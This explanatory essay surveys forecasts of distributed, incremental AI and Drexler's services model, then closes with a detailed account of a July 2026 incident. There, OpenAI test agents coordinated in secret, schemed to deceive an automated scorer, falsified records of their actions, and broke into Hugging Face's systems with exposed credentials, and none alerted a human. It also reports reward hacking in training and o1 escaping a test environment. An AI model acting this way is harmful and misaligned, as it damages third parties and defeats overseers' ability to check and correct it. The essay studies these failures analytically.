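# Why people who expect distributed AI disagree about its risks

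## What distributed and incremental AI means, and who expects it

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence differ on how many systems will matter and how suddenly the change will come. AI is distributed when many developers own capable systems, people use them for many purposes, and no single system or owner dominates. Progress is incremental when AI improves in many steps, none of which gives any owner a decisive lead over everyone else. Several of the best-known writers on AI risk expect both but disagree about whether the result will be safe.

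The rival forecast is older and dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, one AI project pulls ahead, its system improves itself very quickly, and the owner or the system itself gains enough power to overrule all rivals. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether that system has the right goals before it pulls ahead. Writers who expect distributed and incremental AI think this scenario is unlikely, and ask what happens when many AI systems take over more and more of the world's work.

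Incremental progress can still be fast. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the idea in measurable terms. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about two decades to double, so even his gradual version would be the fastest economic change in history. The two parts of the forecast, distributed and incremental, could also come true separately. Several companies could make the same sudden jump within weeks of one another, or one company could pull ahead in small steps until nobody could catch it.

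People who share the forecast disagree over a crux, which is a question that would change a person's conclusion if its answer changed. Proof that companies can slow down together would reassure someone who fears distributed AI because competition leaves companies no time to check their systems. It would do much less to reassure someone who worries that governments will stop listening to citizens they no longer need.

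### Who draws which conclusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer whose early work was on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI will arrive as a widening range of services. An AI service performs a bounded task on request and then stops. His example is a translation system that could draw on more knowledge than any human translator has and still have no plans of its own. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Drexler treats agents as one product among many and concludes that problems with what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable.

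Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to grow as most technologies have, through many small innovations across the economy. He compares AI systems that work for people to employees, whose interests never quite match their employers', and he expects competition and law to limit the mismatch. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, giving institutions time to respond, because organisations take far longer to adopt a method than researchers take to invent it.

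Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He worries about alignment, the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it serves want. Developers find it easiest to train a system on a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want. For example, they might train it to raise reported customer satisfaction rather than to make customers better off. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a society that hands more and more decisions to systems that excel at raising proxies, and gradually loses the ability to control its own direction.

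Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked at the University of California, Berkeley, focuses on how AI systems interact. In a 2021 essay, he describes automated companies that trade mostly with one another and outgrow every company that keeps people in charge, although nobody in the story intends harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors start with institutions. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because these institutions need people's labour, taxes and consent, and they fear that this will end once AI supplies the same things more cheaply.

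| | Expects | Fears |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A widening range of AI services, some of which develop new services | Bad actors with powerful services; people who use services to build dangerous agents |
| Hanson | Many small innovations across the economy | Little from AI's goals, although AIs may come to own most capital |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades of gradual adoption | Inequality, job losses, concentrated power |
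| Christiano | Fast but continuous growth, with AI in most decisions | Systems that raise proxies until people can no longer correct course |
| Critch | Automated companies in competition | Production that uses up what people need to live |
| Kulveit and co-authors | AI that replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and government | Institutions that stop serving people for good |

The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" don't describe these people well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do real damage, as earlier technologies did. Drexler titled one of his chapters "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Hanson accepts that AIs may come to own most capital, which Kulveit and his co-authors would count as a large part of the catastrophe they warn about. He and they disagree at least as much about how bad that outcome would be as about how likely it is.

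Much of the confusion arises because people use the word "risk" for at least three outcomes. One is human extinction. Another is a lasting loss of human influence, which would leave people alive, perhaps even comfortable, but unable to change the direction of events. The third is ordinary harm, such as unemployment, inequality, accidents, fraud and surveillance. Critch writes mainly about extinction, Kulveit and his co-authors mainly about lost influence, and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about ordinary harm. Some of their claims are therefore compatible, since ordinary harm could be the main problem for the next twenty years and a lasting loss of influence could still follow.

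### Whether AI is distributed and incremental in late 2026

The best single record of which AI model leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

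That count overstates how often the lead changes hands, because it tracks models rather than companies. Five of the six longest leads belong to OpenAI, and some were consecutive. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days and its o1 then held it for another 98, so the company led for more than six months without a break. The margins are thin, though. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June, scores 161.0, each with a confidence interval more than ten points wide.

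Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. The gap in time may be longer, because about 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. On either estimate, open-weight models match today's best closed models within a year, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

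Computing power is less evenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and OpenAI about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. It estimates just under 10²⁵ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Few organisations can pay for the larger runs, and every model that scores above 155 in the table comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But other developers have so far followed soon after. DeepSeek's model almost matched GPT-5's score about eight months later, with about a seventh of the computation.

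AI's growing part in AI research could change that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. By September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic had put the share at under 1% in February. The number calls for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Drexler predicted this sort of task-by-task automation, and he allowed that it could accompany strong centralization as easily as weak.

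Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong the feedback must be before AI progress speeds itself up with no extra researchers or computers. They start from algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. Existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new improvements. They also raise the capability of AI systems, *C*, and more capable systems help to find further improvements. Each of these links has an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. With *Ȧ* for the pace at which new improvements arrive, progress accelerates by itself when

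$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here ε with the subscript *Ȧ,A* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of discovery, and the product is the effect through AI's own research. If the sum exceeds 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find and steady growth takes ever more researchers. AI's own research would have to add enough to bring the sum above 1, and a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken its contribution.

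Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point of capability on Epoch's index. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, though the gain has been rising. The estimate is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers and is very uncertain. Two of the nine economists called the calibration very loose in a July note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

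Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the non-profit eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Since October 2025 the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, it also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

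Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic knows something about speeding up research that at least some of its rivals do not. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that the company also has three unreleased models that are better than any the public has seen. A public index can miss such a lead for months.

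Ajeya Cotra, who works at the non-profit but took no part in the assessment, went further than her colleagues. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that it already has. She added that what she calls a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, a condition that Cunningham and colleagues found unmet in September.

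So far, none of this has put one system far ahead of the rest. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. But if a company kept progressing 1.9 times as fast as a rival, its lead would grow by about eleven months of the rival's progress every year and would soon exceed the short leads of 2024 to 2026. If its rivals sped up equally, AI would stay distributed but change faster. The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI and Google have kept up.

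### Five questions behind the disagreement

If AI does stay distributed and incremental, how dangerous it is depends on five further questions. Drexler's reassurance depends on who sets the AI systems' goals and whether the systems keep to the tasks people give them. Hanson and Christiano disagree about whether people can still trust measured results once capable systems are working to improve those results. Critch and Christiano disagree about how strongly competition favors companies that hand control to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on institutions keeping pace with AI as it spreads. Kulveit and his co-authors ask whether those institutions will keep serving people whose work they no longer need.

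## Drexler's AI services: goals set by people, task by task

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, which collects documents he shared between 2016 and 2018, Drexler disputes Bostrom's scenario, in which the advanced AI is a single mind that pursues a goal. He claims that a large set of services could offer everything such a mind would, and that none of them would need a long-term goal. If he is right, people can keep setting the goals even after AI systems far surpass them in skill.

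### How limited tasks add up to general capability

The danger Drexler wants to avoid comes from long-term goals. Bostrom had argued that almost any such goal gives an AI system reason to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Even modest goals can have this effect. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine whose only aim was to play the best possible chess might turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

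Drexler accepts this argument but thinks it applies to fewer systems than people assume. Owning more computers next year would not help his translation system, because its task ends once it has translated the current sentence. A more intelligent system would translate the sentence better, but its task would still end there. He adds that developers who reward speed and low cost remove computation that doesn't help with the task, which would include any planning for world domination.

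A collection of translators and image recognizers would still be narrow. It becomes general when it includes a service that develops new services, so that people can order capabilities that don't exist yet. Development also divides into limited tasks, such as interpreting the request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, building and testing the product, and upgrading it after complaints. In machine translation, one system can search for better network designs, another can train the network, and the trained network can translate. Each system stops when its task is done, and none rewrites itself.

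AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually take over any human task, it can gradually take over AI research too. Drexler concludes that AI as a field could improve itself very quickly without any single system improving itself.

Drexler also separates learning from acting. A person does both with the same brain, but developers can train a model, freeze it and release copies that no longer change. His example is self-driving cars that send their experience to a central developer. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times faster than one, and a person's correction of one mistake applies to the whole fleet. Each car therefore needs less human supervision as the fleet grows.

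### A cancer treatment, step by step

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the example of curing cancer to show what could go wrong with one powerful agent. If people told it to cure cancer without harming the patient, it might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments, because the instruction doesn't forbid any of this. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system such a task. Authority over medical research is already divided among laboratories that run experiments, funders that allocate money, rival groups that review each other's work, and regulators that set limits. AI could take over the technical jobs one at a time and leave that division in place.

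The following example combines the roles in Drexler's chapter on medical research with the sequence of steps in his chapter on engineering design. A public health agency might set the goal of developing a drug against pancreatic cancer. Its staff would talk to a system that turns ordinary language into a technical specification and asks about anything they left out, such as how much liver damage patients would tolerate. Another system would predict what people are likely to object to, based on law, news, fiction and other records of human opinion.

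Several design systems would then compete. Each would propose a molecule, simulate its effects, score it against the specification and try again. Developers would reward a separate group of systems for finding faults in the proposals. One might look for toxicity, another for errors in the simulation, and a third for ethical problems in the planned trials.

The agency's scientists would choose among the surviving proposals, using a menu that lists the costs, benefits and risks of each and leaves out any option that another beats on every count. Once they had chosen, one system would plan the chemistry, another would run the laboratory robots and a third would analyse the results, each within a fixed budget. If the project needed a better predictor of liver damage, its managers would order one from a development service. Regulators would decide whether to allow trials, and patients and physicians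 would decide on treatment. Monitoring systems would report side effects, and the scientists would revise the plan.

All this protects people only if the design systems can't talk them into bad choices. Suppose developers reward a system for the results its advice brings about, and advice that people reject earns nothing. For a piece of advice *a* that leads to a result of value *V*, the system's expected reward is

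$$P(\text{people accept } a)\times E[V \mid \text{people carry out } a]$$

The system can raise the product of these two factors, the chance of acceptance and the value of the result, by designing a better drug or by making people more likely to accept the drug it has. If an honest description has a 40% chance of acceptance and one that hides a side effect has an 80% chance, hiding it doubles the reward for as long as the damage stays out of the measured result. Drexler would reward the system only for the value of the result if the plan were carried out, which doesn't depend on whether people accept it, so the system would gain nothing from persuasion. But somebody still has to estimate the value of plans that nobody carries out. If a person makes that estimate by reading the proposal, the system is again rewarded for persuasion.

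### Why the checkers must differ from one another

Critics are useless if they help hide the faults they are supposed to find. Drexler assumes that any single system might try to deceive people, and asks which arrangements would make joint deception fail. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
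| Few systems | Many systems |
| A deception that works even if some refuse to join | A deception that fails if one system refuses |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that every system can observe | One-off decisions, mostly hidden from other systems |
| Systems that all know these facts | Systems that don't know most of them |

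Drexler thinks good engineering leads to the right-hand column anyway. A developer who wants better answers will ask several systems and have others criticise the results. If the developer uses frozen copies, which don't remember earlier problems, each problem becomes a one-off decision. Some writers have suggested that superintelligent systems would work out that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. Drexler answers that they would also work out that different systems exist, some of them assigned to expose them. He quotes with approval Christiano, who is pessimistic for other reasons but wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions".

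Several critics are much more likely to catch a deceptive proposal if they have different blind spots. Suppose each critic has a 60% chance of exposing the proposal. If five critics succeed or fail independently, it gets past all of them about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spots, it gets past them 40% of the time, the same as with one critic, even if the copies don't collude.

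Diversity among AI systems may be harder to get than Drexler expected. The three companies behind the best models train them on much of the same public text and borrow one another's methods. A developer who builds both the designer and the critic from one model gives them a shared history, which Drexler advised against. Different training, information and instructions would help, as would a critic from a rival company. Each costs money, though, and the buyer of a cheap service may never find out that its designer and critic are the same model.

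### Requests, training and the market

A system's goals can come from the user's request, from its training or from the market, which determines which systems stay in use. Training and the market can produce goals that nobody requested. In the cancer project, the health agency requests a safe and effective drug, but training might reward high scores in a simulator, so that the design system becomes good at finding molecules whose scores are better than their real effects. Hospitals might also keep buying whichever system makes the most appealing proposals, even if another system's proposals are better, and developers would copy it.

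Drexler's optimistic conclusion holds only if people's requests shape what AI services do more than training and competition do. People have little control if training has put the same fault into every option they can choose from, or if they reject a manipulative adviser while the rest of the market buys it. The scheme shows that people can set the goals task by task, but whether they will depends on how strongly training and competition work against this.

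Drexler confidently contrasts training with evolution in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of 27 newsletter posts from around the end of 2025. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation came before everything else. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the objective. A model can reason about survival, or imitate someone who cares about it, without being organised around it.

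*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, argue that systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The case shows that a system can overstep its limits to finish a bounded task. It doesn't show that o1 cared about its own survival, so it doesn't refute Drexler's point about evolution. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* counts such failures among the real risks, along with systems that merely appear to share their developers' goals, and treats them as problems for engineering and governance.

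Drexler concedes that if developers succeed by attracting demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He writes that AI systems will have "enormous scope" to please the people they harm. He also finds all five of Bostrom's dangerous aims in the economy as a whole. Software that customers value stays in use, for example, and systems that sell useful services acquire resources. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light without planning to, and insists that they don't amount to a will. That distinction is fair, but people can still lose out to such tendencies, and Critch bases much of his case on competition of this kind.

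### Whether tools turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated) that people won't stay with "tool" AIs, which provide information and leave every action to people. His economic argument starts with the delay people add. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, even infinitely fast machines can't speed up the job by more than a factor of 1/*h*. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for human approval can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival system that needs no approval.

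"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human contribution can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among several moves that the computer suggested, which is the job Drexler gives to people. By about 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, including slips of the mouse. By then, people contributed mostly by preparing openings in advance.

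He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to look at, which examples to study and which experiments to run. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well. The argument is sound as far as performance goes, but most of his technical examples are choices about the computation itself, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a problem. A system can make these choices without any plans for the outside world. The economic argument is the more serious objection to Drexler's view, because it concerns the actions that Drexler reserves for people.

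In reply, Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agrees that the need for speed will push people to hand missile guidance and financial trading over to AI. Strategic decisions allow more time, have higher stakes, and often involve disagreement about what people want. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader loses little by choosing among them instead of handing over the decision. Where events move fast, people can approve the response in advance, as American nuclear planners have done for decades. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

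This is convincing about presidents and chief executives, who have strong reasons to hold on to power, but less so about the thousands of mid-level decisions in a company, such as whom to hire, what to buy and which customers to drop. Few people have their authority at stake in these decisions, which together may determine more than the company's strategy does. The chess players also kept their right to choose, but they lost influence because they stopped improving on the computer's first suggestion. A leader could likewise keep formal authority while approving whatever comes first on the menu.

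Another argument is that a tool might recommend that people let it act on its own. The short post *Tools want to become agents* describes someone who asks a tool for the best plan that his resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. In Drexler's scheme that would still be only a proposal, which critics could attack and people could refuse. But people would then be refusing the option that is best by every measure they gave the system.

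### Combined services and dangerous users

Limited services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent, a possibility that the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah raised in comments on the report. For example, a company could connect services for market research, product design, advertising and purchasing, and pass the profits back to a planning service that decides what to do next. Although each service stops when it finishes its task, the loop as a whole keeps acquiring resources and working around obstacles for as long as the company lets it run.

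Drexler acknowledges that no bright line separates agents from other systems, and that connected services could develop risky behaviour that nobody intended. He names autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint as a source of enormous risk. But he argues that engineers can see the parts, test them one by one, and learn to avoid combinations that misbehave. That should be easier than controlling a single opaque system that keeps rewriting itself. However, someone has to be responsible for the whole loop, and it's unclear who that would be when the services belong to several companies. Drexler leaves the question of when services can be combined safely to further research.

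People with bad intentions could also use obedient services to plan a crime or to build the kind of open-ended agent that Drexler's scheme is meant to make unnecessary. Drexler argues that few people will want such an agent once safe services can do the same work, and he treats the remaining danger as a problem of bad actors. To counter them, he relies on defenders who already have powerful services and could use far greater resources than any attacker to watch for threats and prepare responses. Drexler says this takes preparation, and the time for it may be short. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so defenders would have to build their protections within that gap and do so again with each new generation.

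### Drexler's later writing and the products now on sale

Drexler now studies the geopolitics of AI at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, according to the *About the Author* page of his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He still holds that safety comes from how people arrange AI systems and doesn't depend on trusting any one of them, as he argued in a January 2025 post, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. But he has increasingly turned his attention to governments, which could use obedient AI against one another. In May 2025 he published *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*.

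Drexler's case against a race is partly mathematical. He assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same value, and supposes that AI could make the world's resources grow a thousandfold. A country that starts with half of them and keeps its share gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of value. Raising its share to 90% would add ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.6. On these numbers, trying for the larger share isn't worth an 8% risk of missing the growth altogether.

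A government may want 90% rather than half because it fears what a rival could do with the other half, and the logarithm describes that fear less well than it describes comfort. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler concedes that abundance alone does nothing for security, and he adds two further conditions. States would need ways to verify one another's activities without exposing every secret, and they would need defensive systems strong enough to make attack pointless. He presents all this as an option to prepare for and does not predict that anyone will take it.

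Drexler claims that AI products have developed in the direction he described. His June 2025 post, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, discusses "agentic" systems in which some models direct other, more specialized ones. He sees such products as ways to organise work on tasks, not as systems that pursue their own goals. *If Anyone Builds It*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, describes the same trend as a deliberate effort by AI companies to build agents, because customers want them and building them makes business sense.

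Both descriptions fit the coding agents that Anthropic's staff and many other programmers now use. A coding agent starts on request and stops when the job is finished, as a service does, but it may take hundreds of steps and choose each one itself. Drexler had already counted "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the products of a development service. He thought a self-rewriting agent with open-ended goals was unnecessary. On that point, the products of 2026 are still closer to his forecast than to Bostrom's.

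He was less accurate about what the parts would look like. In 2019 he doubted that developers would gain much by training a single system on radically different tasks, and expected them to combine specialized systems instead. The leading models of 2026 can each translate, write software, analyse data and draw up plans. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler answers that being a generalist has become one more specialized role.

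A system that can only turn one text into another can't go beyond its task, but a general model with access to a computer stays within its task only if its training and access restrictions hold. Sometimes they don't. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had given a bounded security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

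## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: how a group of agents went beyond its task

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, running in a security test. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission and about 700 that joined the attack.

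### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI had given each agent a narrow task. Its test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks, in each of which the agent must use a specific security flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the agents' full capabilities.

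Many of the tasks probably had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of them. An agent with such a task could have reported failure, but these agents rarely gave up. On July 8, one of them noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board, and by July 13 they had sent over 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

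### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They held off submitting the flags because they had read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flag alone would have earned full marks.

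The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their chance of success to run experiments that might crash their systems but would teach the other agents something about the scorer. Agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, and the investigators found at least 96 that had done so, all in small tests.

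The attack grew out of this project. Agents sought private data at Hugging Face that might include records of earlier test runs and show how the scorer worked. On July 10 they found login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day hundreds of agents dropped other work to join, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

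Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, more than to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model identified information about the scorer as a motive for 97 of them, and solutions or other agents' records as a motive for 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but the conclusion makes sense because many agents had already decided that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

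Other accounts differ. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. In October, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of American press reports, described the attack as an attempt to hide earlier cheating. Many agents did aim to hide their cheating from the scorer, but they went to Hugging Face to find out what the scorer would check for.

### Who supplied the goal

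Nobody at OpenAI requested the attack. The agents' instructions ruled out every method except the specified flaw, so an agent that followed them literally would have stopped. Early coverage leaned toward the simplest explanation, that the agents took their instructions too literally. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. But the agents discussed the rule at length, and one wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents were pursuing a passing score, which OpenAI had meant only as a sign that they had done the task.

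A second explanation blames the test. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way, a shared service let them find one another, and the largest computing budgets gave them days to keep trying. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason. The scoring didn't help either. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, as Financiarul reported. If failure scores 0 and success scores 1, any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile. Suppose instead that detected cheating costs *c* points. An agent that escapes detection with probability *q* then gains from cheating, on average, only if

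$$q > (1-q)\,c$$

With a nine-point penalty, an agent would need a better than 90% chance of avoiding the penalty to gain on average. But a test score doesn't by itself change a model, so this incentive matters only if the agents had already learned to respond to such scores.

OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that the agents had learned in training to go beyond their tasks. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing inputs against a hidden copy. The agent found a way to reach the copy, submitted an exact duplicate and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and unauthorised probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had also trained that model to persist and to work with other agents. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes through the same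 kind of service since May.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The company repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, and the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, including one in which it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

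The faults in the test explain which agents looked for a way around it, and training best explains why so many of them continued after recognising that they were breaking the rules. Instructions still matter. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The evidence on training comes only from OpenAI, because its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

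Agents also gave one another goals. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 25 were acting at least partly on tasks that other agents had assigned or divided up. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the same coordinator. In Drexler's scheme, a person starts each chain of tasks, but many of these chains began with an agent that nobody had put in charge.

### Whether the agents checked one another

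Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds, and one refused to take part. Another decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied.

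None of these agents alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Those few wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and none looked for a way. Agents did raise the alarm about some problems, but only on the message board, where most of the other participants were also attackers.

If each of the 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million (0.99¹²⁰⁰). Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or whatever kept one agent from alerting someone also kept the others from doing so. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal model, and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

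The same arithmetic lies behind Drexler's demand for checkers that differ from one another. If ten checkers each miss a fault one time in ten, all ten miss it once in ten billion cases when their mistakes are independent (0.1¹⁰), but one time in ten when they are copies. Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Let *s* be the share of faults that lie in a blind spot common to all ten, and *m* the chance that any one checker misses one of the other faults. Then

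$$P(\text{all ten miss}) = s + (1-s)\,m^{10}$$

If 1% of faults fall in the common blind spot and each checker misses one in ten overall, *m* is about 0.09 and the second term is negligible. About 1% of faults then get past all ten checkers, a hundred million times as many as if the checkers were independent. Adding more checkers can't bring the figure below 1% unless at least one of them lacks that blind spot.

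Drexler would assign agents to look for faults and reward them for reporting any. Nobody had done that here, so the incident isn't a direct test of his proposal. Still, the agents developed a working system of assignments, vetoes and signed messages within days, and they used it mostly to cheat more efficiently. Developers can't assume that agents will check each other just because there are many of them.

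The investigation had a similar problem. It covered about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. An early search for deception also missed the falsified records. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but wrote that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the findings about motives, and about how rarely agents considered raising an alarm, are less certain.

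### Who noticed, and who acted

According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out unusual events. This was an independent check because a different company ran it, used different data and had a strong incentive to find intruders. Most of the activity ended early on July 12, when many agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

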